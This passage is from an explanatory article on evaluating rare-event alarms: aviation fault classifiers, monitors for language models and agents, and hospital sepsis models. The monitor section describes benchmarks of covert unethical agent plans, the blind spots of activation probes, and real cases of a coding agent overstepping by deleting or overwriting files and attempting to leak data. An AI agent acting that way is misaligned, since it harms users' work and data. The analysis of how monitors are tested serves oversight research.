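| The same, with a gap at each boundary | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Whole flights kept together | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

AUC hardly changes between the splits, but AUPRC falls by 0.11 to 0.14. Adding the gaps also cut the number of positive test windows from 3,602 to 1,248, so some of that fall may come from a change in prevalence rather than from removing overlap.

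The event scores are closer to what an operator would experience. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.41 would mean that 41% of failures set off an alarm and 41% of alarms were real. Even these scores are optimistic, because Wei and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest window-level F1 on the test labels. They disclose this and describe the F1 values as upper bounds. They also filled gaps in the sensor data using readings from before and after each gap. A drone in flight doesn't have the later readings, and they note that a live version would need another method.

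A simpler model using only basic summaries of each window, such as averages and ranges, scored slightly higher by event on both stricter splits (0.490 against 0.477, and 0.4111 against 0.4108), but these differences are well within the variation between runs. The extra measurements improved the ranking of windows but did not visibly improve the alarms.

The overall scores also don't show how widely results differed between kinds of failure. With whole flights kept together, AUPRC was 0.66 for faults in external position data and 0.10 for faults in measuring altitude. The first kind had more positive windows, which raises AUPRC by itself, but by far too little to explain the gap. On average, the test sets contained only 29 events of the first kind, 15 of the second and six mechanical or electrical failures.

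Wei and colleagues also tried the method on 46 recordings of a fixed-wing drone and got an AUPRC of 0.93. This isn't comparable with the 0.64, because AUPRC depends on the share of positive windows, which was 18% in the drone recordings.

The diversion study by Aly and colleagues shows how splitting the data too late can affect a classifier's score. They had about 61,000 flights from one month, all involving New York airports, of which 127 were diverted. A random forest trained on the real records had an AUPRC of 0.066, which rose to 0.44 after they added 1,000 synthetic diversions from a neural network.

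The network had been trained on all 127 diversions, including those in the test set. Aly and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each network and kept the one with the best combined score. The AUPRC they reported made up a quarter of that score. So the gain mixes any real benefit with information from the test flights and selection on the test score. Another setting of the same network, which did better on a different part of the combined score, reached an AUPRC of only 0.26.

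They checked whether the synthetic flights were near-copies of real ones and found none, but the check compared only numerical measurements, such as times and delays. The random forest also uses the aircraft's registration and its departure and destination airports, and a synthetic flight could repeat all three from a diversion in the test set and still pass the check. A clean test would set aside some of the diversions for testing before training the network on the rest.

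### Sorting accidents from incidents

*Data-Driven Decision-Making in Aviation Safety Management Systems* (Sharma, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) uses 17,275 reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board, covering January 2015 to July 2025. Of these, 15,870 describe accidents and 1,405 describe incidents, which are less serious. The rare class is therefore the less dangerous one, unlike in the studies above. Incidents make up 8.1% of the reports (the paper prints 9.14%), and the scores below are calculated with incidents as the positive class.

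Sharma and colleagues trained three models with and without SMOTE, which they correctly applied only to the training data.

| Model | Recall, before and after SMOTE | Precision, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 27%, 84% | 68%, 43% | 93%, 90% |
| Support vector machine | 26%, 87% | 69%, 39% | 93%, 88% |
| XGBoost | 29%, 88% | 68%, 43% | 93%, 90% |

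A rule that called every report an accident would be 92% accurate. The models barely beat that rule before SMOTE and fall below it afterwards. Recall rises a lot, but the rise could come entirely from a shift in the threshold. Sharma and colleagues report AUC only for the models trained with SMOTE (0.92 to 0.94), so we can't tell from their results whether SMOTE improved the ranking.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that airlines could use such models to identify hazards in their own safety data. The class ratio would be reversed there because, as they note, accidents are far less common than incidents in daily operations. After SMOTE, the random forest correctly classifies 90% of accidents and misclassifies 16% of incidents as accidents. In the Board's data, 98% of the reports it labels as accidents are accidents. If accidents made up 1% of an airline's reports, that figure would be about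 5% at the same error rates.

The models may also have learned patterns in how investigators fill in forms. The flight plan type is blank in 40% of the reports, and Sharma and colleagues coded blanks as "unknown". If investigators leave more fields blank for incidents, a model can identify an incident from the blanks without using any information about the flight.

More fundamentally, the database contains only reports of things that have already gone wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how many false alarms such a model would raise on uneventful flights.

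### The US Army's choice of score

Engineers at the US Army's Aviation Engineering Directorate, which certifies the airworthiness of Army aircraft, wanted machine-learned alarms for helicopter gearboxes that would outperform the vibration alarms already on board. They trained tens of thousands of models on data with 35 healthy cases for each faulty one and compared them mainly by informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. To choose among the final 15 models, they set separate requirements for recall and the false-alarm rate.

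In *Validating Machine-learned Diagnostic Classifiers in Safety Critical Applications with Imbalanced Populations*, Wade, Wilson and colleagues (2018) then used simulations to examine that choice. They framed the problem as a test for people about to turn into zombies, but based the numbers on gearbox data. Readings for the positives follow a bell curve with mean 10.5 and standard deviation 2. Readings for the negatives follow a Rayleigh distribution with scale 3, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail overlapping the positive readings, so the share of negatives above a threshold t is exp(−t²/18).

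Wade and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples at each class ratio, from 499 negatives per positive down to equal numbers. In each sample, a program found the threshold that maximised each of four scores: accuracy, F1, informedness and weighted accuracy. In a second simulation, they kept the ratio at 499 to 1 and increased the sample size from 1,000 to 72,000.

With equal numbers, all four scores led to nearly the same threshold, with a recall of about 96% and an error rate of about 5%. The choice of score made a large difference at 499 to 1 in the largest samples, and a builder who works only with balanced data would miss this. The table applies the results to 100,000 gearbox checks, 200 of them on faulty gearboxes. Wade and colleagues give the false-alarm rates as nearly zero, 0.001 and 0.06, but the counts in the first two rows use more exact values calculated from the two curves.

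| Score used to pick the threshold | Recall | Faults caught (of 200) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 34 | 19 | 64% |
| F1 | 42% | 84 | 135 | 38% |
| Informedness | 96% | 192 | 6,000 | 3% |

The directorate concluded that informedness and weighted accuracy are better than F1 and accuracy for safety-critical parts. Wade and colleagues reason that the true ratio of healthy to faulty parts is often unknown, so a score that depends less on that ratio is safer. They also value informedness because it errs on the side of caution, which keeps recall high.

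That caution produces about 31 false alarms for each real one. Moving from the F1 threshold to the informedness threshold catches 108 more faults and adds about 5,900 false alarms, or 54 for each extra fault. A gearbox failure in flight can kill everyone on board, so an operator might well accept 54 unnecessary inspections to prevent one, but might not if each false alarm grounded a helicopter for days.

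Neither threshold is based on the operator's costs, though. At this class ratio, one more catch raises informedness as much as 499 more false alarms lower it. An operator who would accept at most 50 false alarms for one more catch should set the threshold at about 8.8, which catches 162 faults with about 1,400 false alarms. The threshold that the scores agree on when the classes are the same size, which Wade and colleagues describe as the correct one, is correct only for an operator whose costs match the class ratio.

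The Army's own data were also much less imbalanced, with 35 healthy cases per faulty one. At that ratio, a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 6% give a precision of 31%. The directorate's preference for informedness is therefore easier to defend for its gearbox project than for the simulation.

Wade and colleagues also report that informedness does slightly better than weighted accuracy when positives are very rare, and they recommend using both. This can't be a real difference between the scores, because their weighted accuracy is balanced accuracy, which equals (informedness + 1) / 2. Both scores must therefore be highest at the same threshold. The gap probably comes from how the program rounded values or broke ties in small samples. A sample of 1,000 at this ratio contains only two positives. In those samples the informedness threshold had a recall of 100%, but this was measured on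 the same two cases that helped to set the threshold.

### What regulators ask of test data

While the directorate's advice concerns scores, EASA's concept paper on machine learning requires test data to be independent of the training data and representative of the intended use. The diversion study fails the first requirement because its synthetic training flights were derived partly from test flights. Wei and colleagues' drone recordings meet it best when no flight is split between the training and test data.

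The requirement that test data be representative is harder to meet. Recalculating precision for the actual frequency of events can correct for a balanced test set, but not for the use of simulated engines or deliberately difficult obstacle courses, whose cases may differ in kind from those in service.

Even when the true ratio is unknown, as the Army objects it often is, a builder can publish recall and the false-alarm rate with their intervals, and add the precision at several plausible prevalences, as in the table for E-Pilots. Each operator can then find the row that fits its own fleet. US airlines should have the data to choose a row, because federal rules require them to run a safety management system, which typically draws on recorded flight data and staff reports.

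### What only data from service can show

One of the diversion models has been tested in a live trial. Aly and colleagues report that Dalmau and Gawinowski grouped the trial's diversions by cause and found that recall ranged from 70% when visibility was extremely poor to zero for storms and for aircraft with only basic equipment. The 32% recall measured on historical data did not reveal this variation. The model also relied on weather observations made close to the arrival time, and its average precision was only 0.08 four hours before arrival, when a dispatcher would have had the most time to act.

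Once crews began to rely on a hard-landing monitor, its precision would become harder to measure. If the crew goes around after an alarm, there is no landing to show whether the alarm was right. The remaining landings would be those where the monitor was silent or the crew ignored its alarm. Precision calculated from those landings alone could be much too high or much too low.

An airline can avoid this with a silent trial, in which the monitor records its alarms but does not show them to the crew. Crews would still go around on some approaches for their own reasons, but the monitor would not influence those decisions. The trial would measure recall, the false-alarm rate and precision under real conditions, but not how crews respond to alarms.

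## Tests of monitors for language models

A monitor for a language model is a classifier that flags harmful text in the model's input or output. Some monitors check users' requests or the model's answers, and others check the actions of an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks on its own, for example by running commands on a computer. An alarm may block a request, stop an action or send the case to a human reviewer. Many monitors are language models themselves. Others are *probes*, small classifiers that take as input the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

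Most real traffic is harmless, and clear examples of an agent misbehaving are hard to collect, so researchers write harmful examples or have another model generate them. They often pair each one with a harmless example on the same subject, so that a monitor can't score well just by recognising the subject. Pairing also fixes the prevalence of harmful examples at 50%.

### A benchmark of matched plans

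*PreAct-Bench* (2026), from King's College London and other institutions, tests whether a monitor can tell from a plan's early steps that the plan will end in wrongdoing. GPT-5-mini, a language model, wrote situations, neutral tasks and hidden unethical aims in five domains: academia, contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. For each task it then wrote two plans of five to ten steps, one honest and one that works towards the hidden aim. The early steps of the second plan look harmless, but the later ones are openly unethical. The monitor sees only the steps before the first open wrongdoing.

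In one example, a professor has to make grading consistent across several teaching assistants. The visible part of the plan includes a detailed rubric, joint training sessions and a final review in which the professor can adjust grades. In the hidden steps, the professor uses that review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only three of 15 models flagged the visible part. Not flagging it seems reasonable, since an honest professor might make the same plan.

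The first drafts of the unethical plans contained phrases, such as "framed as", that revealed they were unethical. The team used fixed rules to remove these phrases, then had a language model rewrite the steps in the tone of the honest plan. They rejected any rewrite that changed more than a quarter of the text. Another model then rated individual steps from the two kinds of plan as about equally ethical.

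Human annotators had an average F1 of 0.91 on a sample of 40 plans per domain. This somewhat overstates their performance, because the team dropped annotators whose F1 was below 0.3. GPT-5-mini had the best F1 among the models, 0.85, but the team left it out of the ranking because that model had written the plans. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen text for harm, had average F1 scores of 0.18 to 0.26.

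### The same results at 8% prevalence

The team also recalculated precision for a prevalence of 8%. The last column below adds the F1 calculated from recall and that precision.

| Monitor | F1 on matched pairs | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 14% | 35% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 31% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.80 | 27% | 89% | 0.80 |
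| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 32% | 45% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.63 | 45% | 83% | 0.66 |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 on the pairs, where half the plans are unethical, and the lowest when 8% are. Its scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 14%, which lowers F1 only slightly on the pairs. If one plan in 1,000 were unethical, only about 0.6% of the model's alarms would be real.

The restatement also changes one of the main findings of *PreAct-Bench*, that models are worse monitors when they reason before answering. Reasoning does lower F1 on the pairs. But it mostly made Qwen3-8B raise fewer alarms, and at 8% the reasoning version has the higher F1. The finding still holds for the larger Qwen3-30B, where reasoning nearly doubled the misses without improving precision.

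The team called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical plans and had a precision of at least 70% at a prevalence of 8%. None of the models in its summary met both conditions.

Two small models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, had an average F1 of 0.667, the same score a monitor would get by flagging every plan in a balanced set. The appendix shows that Gemma3-4B flagged nearly every plan in four of the five domains, where it missed at most 0.5% of unethical plans and its restated precision was 8%, the same as the prevalence. The published figures for Qwen3-0.6B conflict. In the appendix, it missed 73% to 78% of unethical plans, which would limit its F1 to about 0.43 on a balanced set. The monitors return a suspicion score from 0 to 100, so the two analyses may have used different thresholds. The daily-life figures for Gemma3-4B conflict in the same way.

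### What a precision of 100% supports

GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in any domain, but the number of harmless cases limits what this result shows, as it did for the message-screening service that Tuzhykov tested. The published miss rates are consistent with about 200 unethical plans per domain, and the paired design implies an equal number of honest plans, or about 1,000 honest plans across all domains. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

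At 8% prevalence that hardly matters, because precision would still be about 95%. At 0.1%, with the measured recall of 69%, the data support a precision of only

0.001 × 0.69 / (0.001 × 0.69 + 0.999 × 0.003) = 19%.

To support a precision of 50%, GPT-5.4 would have to pass about 4,300 honest plans without a false alarm.

The 8% figure is a rough estimate of how many requests to chatbots are malicious, and the team acknowledges that this is not the rate at which models misbehave. The share of malicious requests also varies with the source and the definition of harm. It was about 0.2% in the Taiwanese chatbot requests that Chu and colleagues screened. Agents may form covert plans far less often than users make malicious requests, so the result at 0.1% deserves at least as much attention as the one at 8%.

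### Thresholds fitted without safe text

Some benchmarks contain no harmless cases. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a classifier that labels Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tested it on a public benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, 505 of which are labelled "crime".

On such a set, flagging every prompt as crime gives an F1 of 0.985 for that category, so choosing the threshold with the best F1 pushes it towards zero. The fitted threshold was 0.025. Fitting also rescaled the model's probabilities, which gave an ordinary safe text a crime probability of about 30%, so the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

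Górski and colleagues found the problem themselves and refitted the same model on 2,297 texts from a collection in which 39% were safe. The table compares the two settings by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

| Data used to fit the thresholds | Safe texts flagged | Macro F1 on mixed texts | Macro F1 on the harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 100% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
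| Mixed texts | 5.5% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

No single setting did well on both. The second is usable, though the mixed texts resemble the training data and about 5% of them appear in it. If one text in 100 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% would give a precision of 16%, even with perfect recall.

The lack of safe text also made the benchmark's headline score, micro F1, nearly meaningless. Micro F1 pools the decisions for all five categories, and labeling all 333 held-out prompts "crime" gives a score of 0.910. With tuned thresholds, the new classifier scored 0.929 and an established one scored 0.903. Górski and colleagues point out this problem, but they still credit synthetic training prompts with raising an earlier version's F1 for crime from 0.675 to 0.985. Flagging every prompt as crime also gives 0.985, so the gain may only reflect a lower threshold.

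### Monitors compared at the same false-alarm rate

F1 can hide differences between monitors even when the test set contains safe text. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a monitor with an F1 of 88.8% on harmful requests, almost the same as the 88.5% of a DeepSeek model. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, which is still a loose limit for a busy service, the Iris monitor caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model only 46.6%.

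Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used the same kind of comparison to test whether a monitor adds anything to a model's own refusals. A model that refuses some requests is a crude classifier with its own recall and false-alarm rate. For each of 15 open models, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, then counted how many harmful requests each caught.

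One study tested 38 ways of reading a model's activations. On held-out requests from the same sources as the training data, the activation monitors had AUCs of at least 0.998, so AUC was no help in choosing between them. The main comparison used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests whose wording is a poor guide to whether they are harmful. The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

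| Monitor | Harmful requests caught at the model's own false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31% |
| Classifier that sees only the text | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained separately | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

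Despite the apparent success of activation monitors in the last row, a monitor that reads activations just before the reply is a poor independent check, because those activations largely reflect whether the model will refuse. Such a monitor would tend to miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

Part of its lead also comes from how the study counted refusals. A program searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and missed refusals worded differently. The researchers audited 135 replies to harmful requests that the program had counted as answers and found that only 13 gave harmful help, so the models' own refusal rate of 32% is too low.

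The matched rate is uncertain because it is based on about 24 refused harmless requests per model. A count of 24 in 536 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 7%. The kind of harmless request matters even more. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests that sound alarming, a probe caught far more harmful requests than the models' refusals did, but it also flagged 59% of another group of harmless requests, of which the models refused 4%. The overall false-alarm rate therefore depends on the mix of harmless requests, which here the benchmark's makers chose.

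Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set monitors' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless real chats. Every monitor caught a larger share of the harmful requests the model refused than of those it answered, although AUC stayed high for most monitors. Overall recall therefore overstates the protection a monitor adds.

### Weighting failures by how common each harm is

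A harm category's share of benchmark test cases usually has little to do with its share of real traffic. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. They propose multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real requests. Their example combines published refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

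| Category | Harmful requests refused | Share of real requests | Harmful requests answered, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column is recalculated from the other two. The paper gives about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but the formula produces those values only if the two prevalences are swapped. The failure rates differ by a factor of nine, and the estimated exposures differ by a factor of at least 800 with either set of figures.

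An operator can apply the same weighting to a monitor, multiplying its miss rate for each category by that category's share of traffic to estimate how many harmful requests of each kind get through. The estimate assumes that the benchmark's prompts are about as hard to classify as real ones, and spectrum bias is a good reason to doubt that.

Frequency alone is also a poor guide to priorities. The monitor in *Iris Content Guard* caught 61% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, well below its overall rate. Such requests are presumably rare, so a score weighted by frequency would barely reflect this weakness, though a single miss could matter more than thousands of others. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting by severity too. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

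### Flag rates on real traffic

A few Anthropic documents report how often the company's monitors raise alarms in real use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that blocks help with dangerous weapons. On 5,000 conversations sampled from the company's chatbot, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a newer system silently on real traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the earlier rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the previous generation flagged only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop came before the new design.

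Nobody labelled this traffic, so the 0.05% of queries flagged includes both real and false alarms. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, a far lower limit than a benchmark with a few hundred safe cases could establish. Precision can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on recall and prevalence. With a recall of 80%, precision would be 16% if one query in 10,000 were harmful and 1.6% if one in 100,000 were. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the system would miss at least half of the harmful queries, because it flags only one query in 2,000.

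Reviewers could measure precision directly by reading a sample of the flagged queries. Recall is much harder to measure, because the misses are among the 99.95% of queries that the monitor did not flag.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-alarm rates for a monitor of Claude Code, a programming agent. The monitor blocks actions that look dangerous or that go beyond what the user asked for. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% for the filter alone and 0.4% for both checks together.

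The second stage also raised the miss rate on a set of real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage would remove about 810 false alarms and miss one more dangerous action. About one in six of the remaining alarms would be real. That share of false alarms may be tolerable for this product, since a blocked agent usually just retries the task another way.

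### Natural and generated misbehaviour

Anthropic also tested the monitor on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, for example by deleting things the user had not asked it to delete, and on 1,000 generated attempts to send private data elsewhere. The monitor missed 17% of the real cases and 5.7% of the generated ones.

With only 52 cases, the interval for the first figure runs from about 8% to 30%, but chance is still unlikely to explain the gap. The two sets also contain different kinds of action, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using generated examples. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some work, and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A generated attempt to leak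 a password is unlikely to include such an ambiguous request, because its author is trying to write something clearly forbidden.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports further tests on a later version of the monitor. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions, and after improvements the monitor missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. In another test, researchers swapped one permission request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions for a clearly dangerous command. The monitor missed 11% of these commands, while the testers approved 86%. This is strong evidence that the monitor catches plainly dangerous commands more reliably than people approving requests in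 a hurry, but the test did not cover cases where the user's permission is ambiguous.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the monitor. Users chose between the two modes themselves, and a language model graded the harm. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

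The plans in *PreAct-Bench* are even less like natural misbehaviour. One model generated them all, and none is longer than ten steps. Each unethical plan has a single hidden aim from the start, whereas an agent that oversteps while trying to help has no hidden aim to detect. The honest plans are artificial too, since the team chose tasks in which cheating would be tempting. The false-alarm rate on routine work could therefore be lower than on the benchmark, or higher if routine work contains things missing from the generated plans.

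Collecting natural cases introduces its own bias. The 52 real actions were found because an employee refused them or a later check flagged them, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. To correct this, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the actions that the monitor let through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 17% of those, they would have to read about 6,000 such actions to find one miss.

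## Alarms observed in service

Hospitals, unlike operators of language-model monitors, record every patient's outcome, whether or not an alarm sounded. Their records show how a learned classifier performs at natural prevalence.

Most of this evidence concerns the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and staff see an alert if the score passes a threshold their hospital chose.

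### The first version

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases with a precision of 12% (cited in Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, 2026).

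Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected a diagnosis that staff had made without it.

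The timing of an alert matters as much as whether there was one. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments where version 1 was live. It raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis, which gives a precision of 31%. But half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun. Only 550 came in the six hours before it, and if only those count as real, precision falls to about 8%. Recall falls from 41% to 10%. (The study gives 14.7%, because it leaves septic patients with alerts outside the six hours out of the total.)

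### Version 2 in four health systems

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, a boosted-tree model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses live scores from 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) in four US health systems that had just switched to version 2. A patient counted as septic if staff had ordered a culture to look for infection and given antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had clearly worsened around that time. The study excluded scores from after sepsis began.

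To compare the sites, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of septic patients. OHSU is Oregon Health & Science University.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate per encounter | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
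| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC per prediction, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Recall per prediction | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Precision per prediction | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The model separated patients best at MetroHealth, but its precision per encounter was higher at OHSU because sepsis was more than three times as common there. With MetroHealth's error rates and OHSU's prevalence, precision would be about 51%. The thresholds also differ so much that a hospital using another's threshold could get a very different recall.

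The sites also treat different patients. At Emory, 72% of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and earlier research suggests that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins later in a stay. The model scored each Michigan patient a median of 93 times, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, so it had more chances to raise a false alarm at Michigan.

The recall of 60% leaves out some of the patients who developed sepsis fastest. Scores from the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded first-hour scores produced before then, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all septic patients, depending on the site, and the share was highest at Michigan. The model could give no reliable warning about them, and counting them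 as missed lowers its recall at Michigan to about 42%.

The last three rows of the table treat every 15-minute score as a separate prediction. A score above the threshold counted as correct if sepsis followed within four hours. One in 24 scores above the threshold was correct at Emory, and one in 69 at Michigan. Much of the drop in precision comes from lower prevalence. The published rates imply that sepsis followed within four hours of only 0.2% to 0.3% of scores, although 2% to 6% of encounters involved sepsis. With the same scores and thresholds, precision rose to between 3% and 5% when the window was 12 hours, and to between 13% and 26% when it covered the rest of the stay.

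Version 2 was still clearly better than version 1, which ran silently alongside it. At 60% recall, version 1 had a precision of 7% to 14% per encounter. Wong and colleagues also checked whether version 2 could warn staff before they suspected sepsis. When they moved the deadline from the onset of sepsis to the first sign of suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics, AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

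### One patient, many scores

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring per patient with scoring per prediction on 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of them with sepsis, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The model ran without showing staff its scores. Per patient, it had an AUC of 0.86 and, at a threshold of 25, a recall of 62% and a precision of 14.5%. Per prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and the precision 4%, or 24 false alarms for each real one.

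The per-patient method reduces each stay to one number, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for a septic patient and the highest score of the whole stay for any other patient.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 20 hours after admission. For simplicity, the model gives one score an hour from hour 2 to hour 19, and the scores at hours 3, 4, 5 and 14 pass the threshold. The per-patient method uses only the scores from hours 12 to 19. It counts the patient as caught because of the alarm at hour 14, and it ignores the three earlier alarms. The per-prediction method counts each hour separately. It records one correct alarm and seven misses in the eight hours from 12 to 19, when every score should pass the threshold, and three false alarms in the ten hours before that, when none should.

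| Method | Catches | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Per prediction | 1 | 7 | 3 |

A patient without sepsis whose score passes the threshold 20 times adds one false alarm when alarms are counted per patient, and 20 when each score is counted separately. The per-patient count therefore leaves out most of the times the model gave no alarm before sepsis, and most of its repeated false alarms.

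Taking the highest score can also inflate a model's AUC when septic patients have more scores than other patients. A patient whose sepsis began at least eight hours after arrival has 32 scores in the window, while a patient without sepsis who left after 4.7 hours, the median at Tufts, has about 19. If the scores were pure noise, the highest of these 51 would be equally likely to be any of them, so it would belong to the septic patient 63% of the time. A model with no skill would therefore have an AUC of 0.63 for such pairs of patients.

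This advantage shrinks because real scores taken 15 minutes apart are similar, and it can reverse when the patient without sepsis stays longer. A quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed for more than 30 hours. Compared with one who had 120 scores, the septic patient would have the highest score only 21% of the time. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the method inflates AUC overall. The ignored alarms and unpenalized silences are stronger evidence for this than the length of stay.

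### What muting does

After a patient's first alarm, hospitals often mute repeat alarms for several hours. In the example, an eight-hour mute starting at hour 3 would silence the alarms at hours 4 and 5 and end before the useful one at hour 14. But if the early alarms had begun at hour 8, the mute would have lasted until hour 16 and silenced the useful alarm as well.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, had silenced the alarms closer to onset. At that AUC, the remaining alarms are a poor guide to when sepsis will begin. However, staff have already had one warning about the patient before a mute begins, and a nurse who responded to it may still be watching.

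In the four health systems, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alarms, but precision stayed low. A mute removes repeat alarms for the same patient but not each patient's first false alarm.

### Why the two studies disagree

The per-patient results of the two studies agree, since the AUC of 0.86 at Tufts lies within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 at the other sites. The per-prediction results differ, with an AUC of 0.62 at Tufts and 0.75 to 0.86 at the other sites. The length of the prediction window cannot explain this difference, because the window at Tufts was eight hours and AUC at the other sites hardly changed between four and 12 hours.

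Tufts used the general version of the model, while the other four sites had tuned it to their own patients. The studies also defined worsening organ function differently. The alerts were live at the other four sites, so they may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that helped to define a case. Each of these differences could lower the Tufts figure, but they should also have lowered its per-patient AUC.

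The main cause is more likely to be how the studies combined their predictions. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same stage of their stay. Wong and colleagues appear to have ranked all the scores together. That raises the AUC if the model scores new arrivals higher than patients on their third day, which is easy because sepsis mostly begins early. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours.

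An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 60% of the scores that precede sepsis come from the first hours of a stay, but only 10% of the other scores do. A rule that gave every patient a high score in those hours and a low score afterwards would have an AUC of 0.75 on all the scores together. Within any one hour, its AUC would be 0.5, because every patient would have the same score. Finding out how much of the real gap this explains would require running both calculations on the same hospital's data.

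The two studies agree much more closely on false alarms. Precision per prediction was 4% at Tufts, and between 2% and 5% at the other sites for windows of 4 and 12 hours. A hospital planning its staffing can rely on these precision figures more than on either AUC.

### The case for scoring by patient

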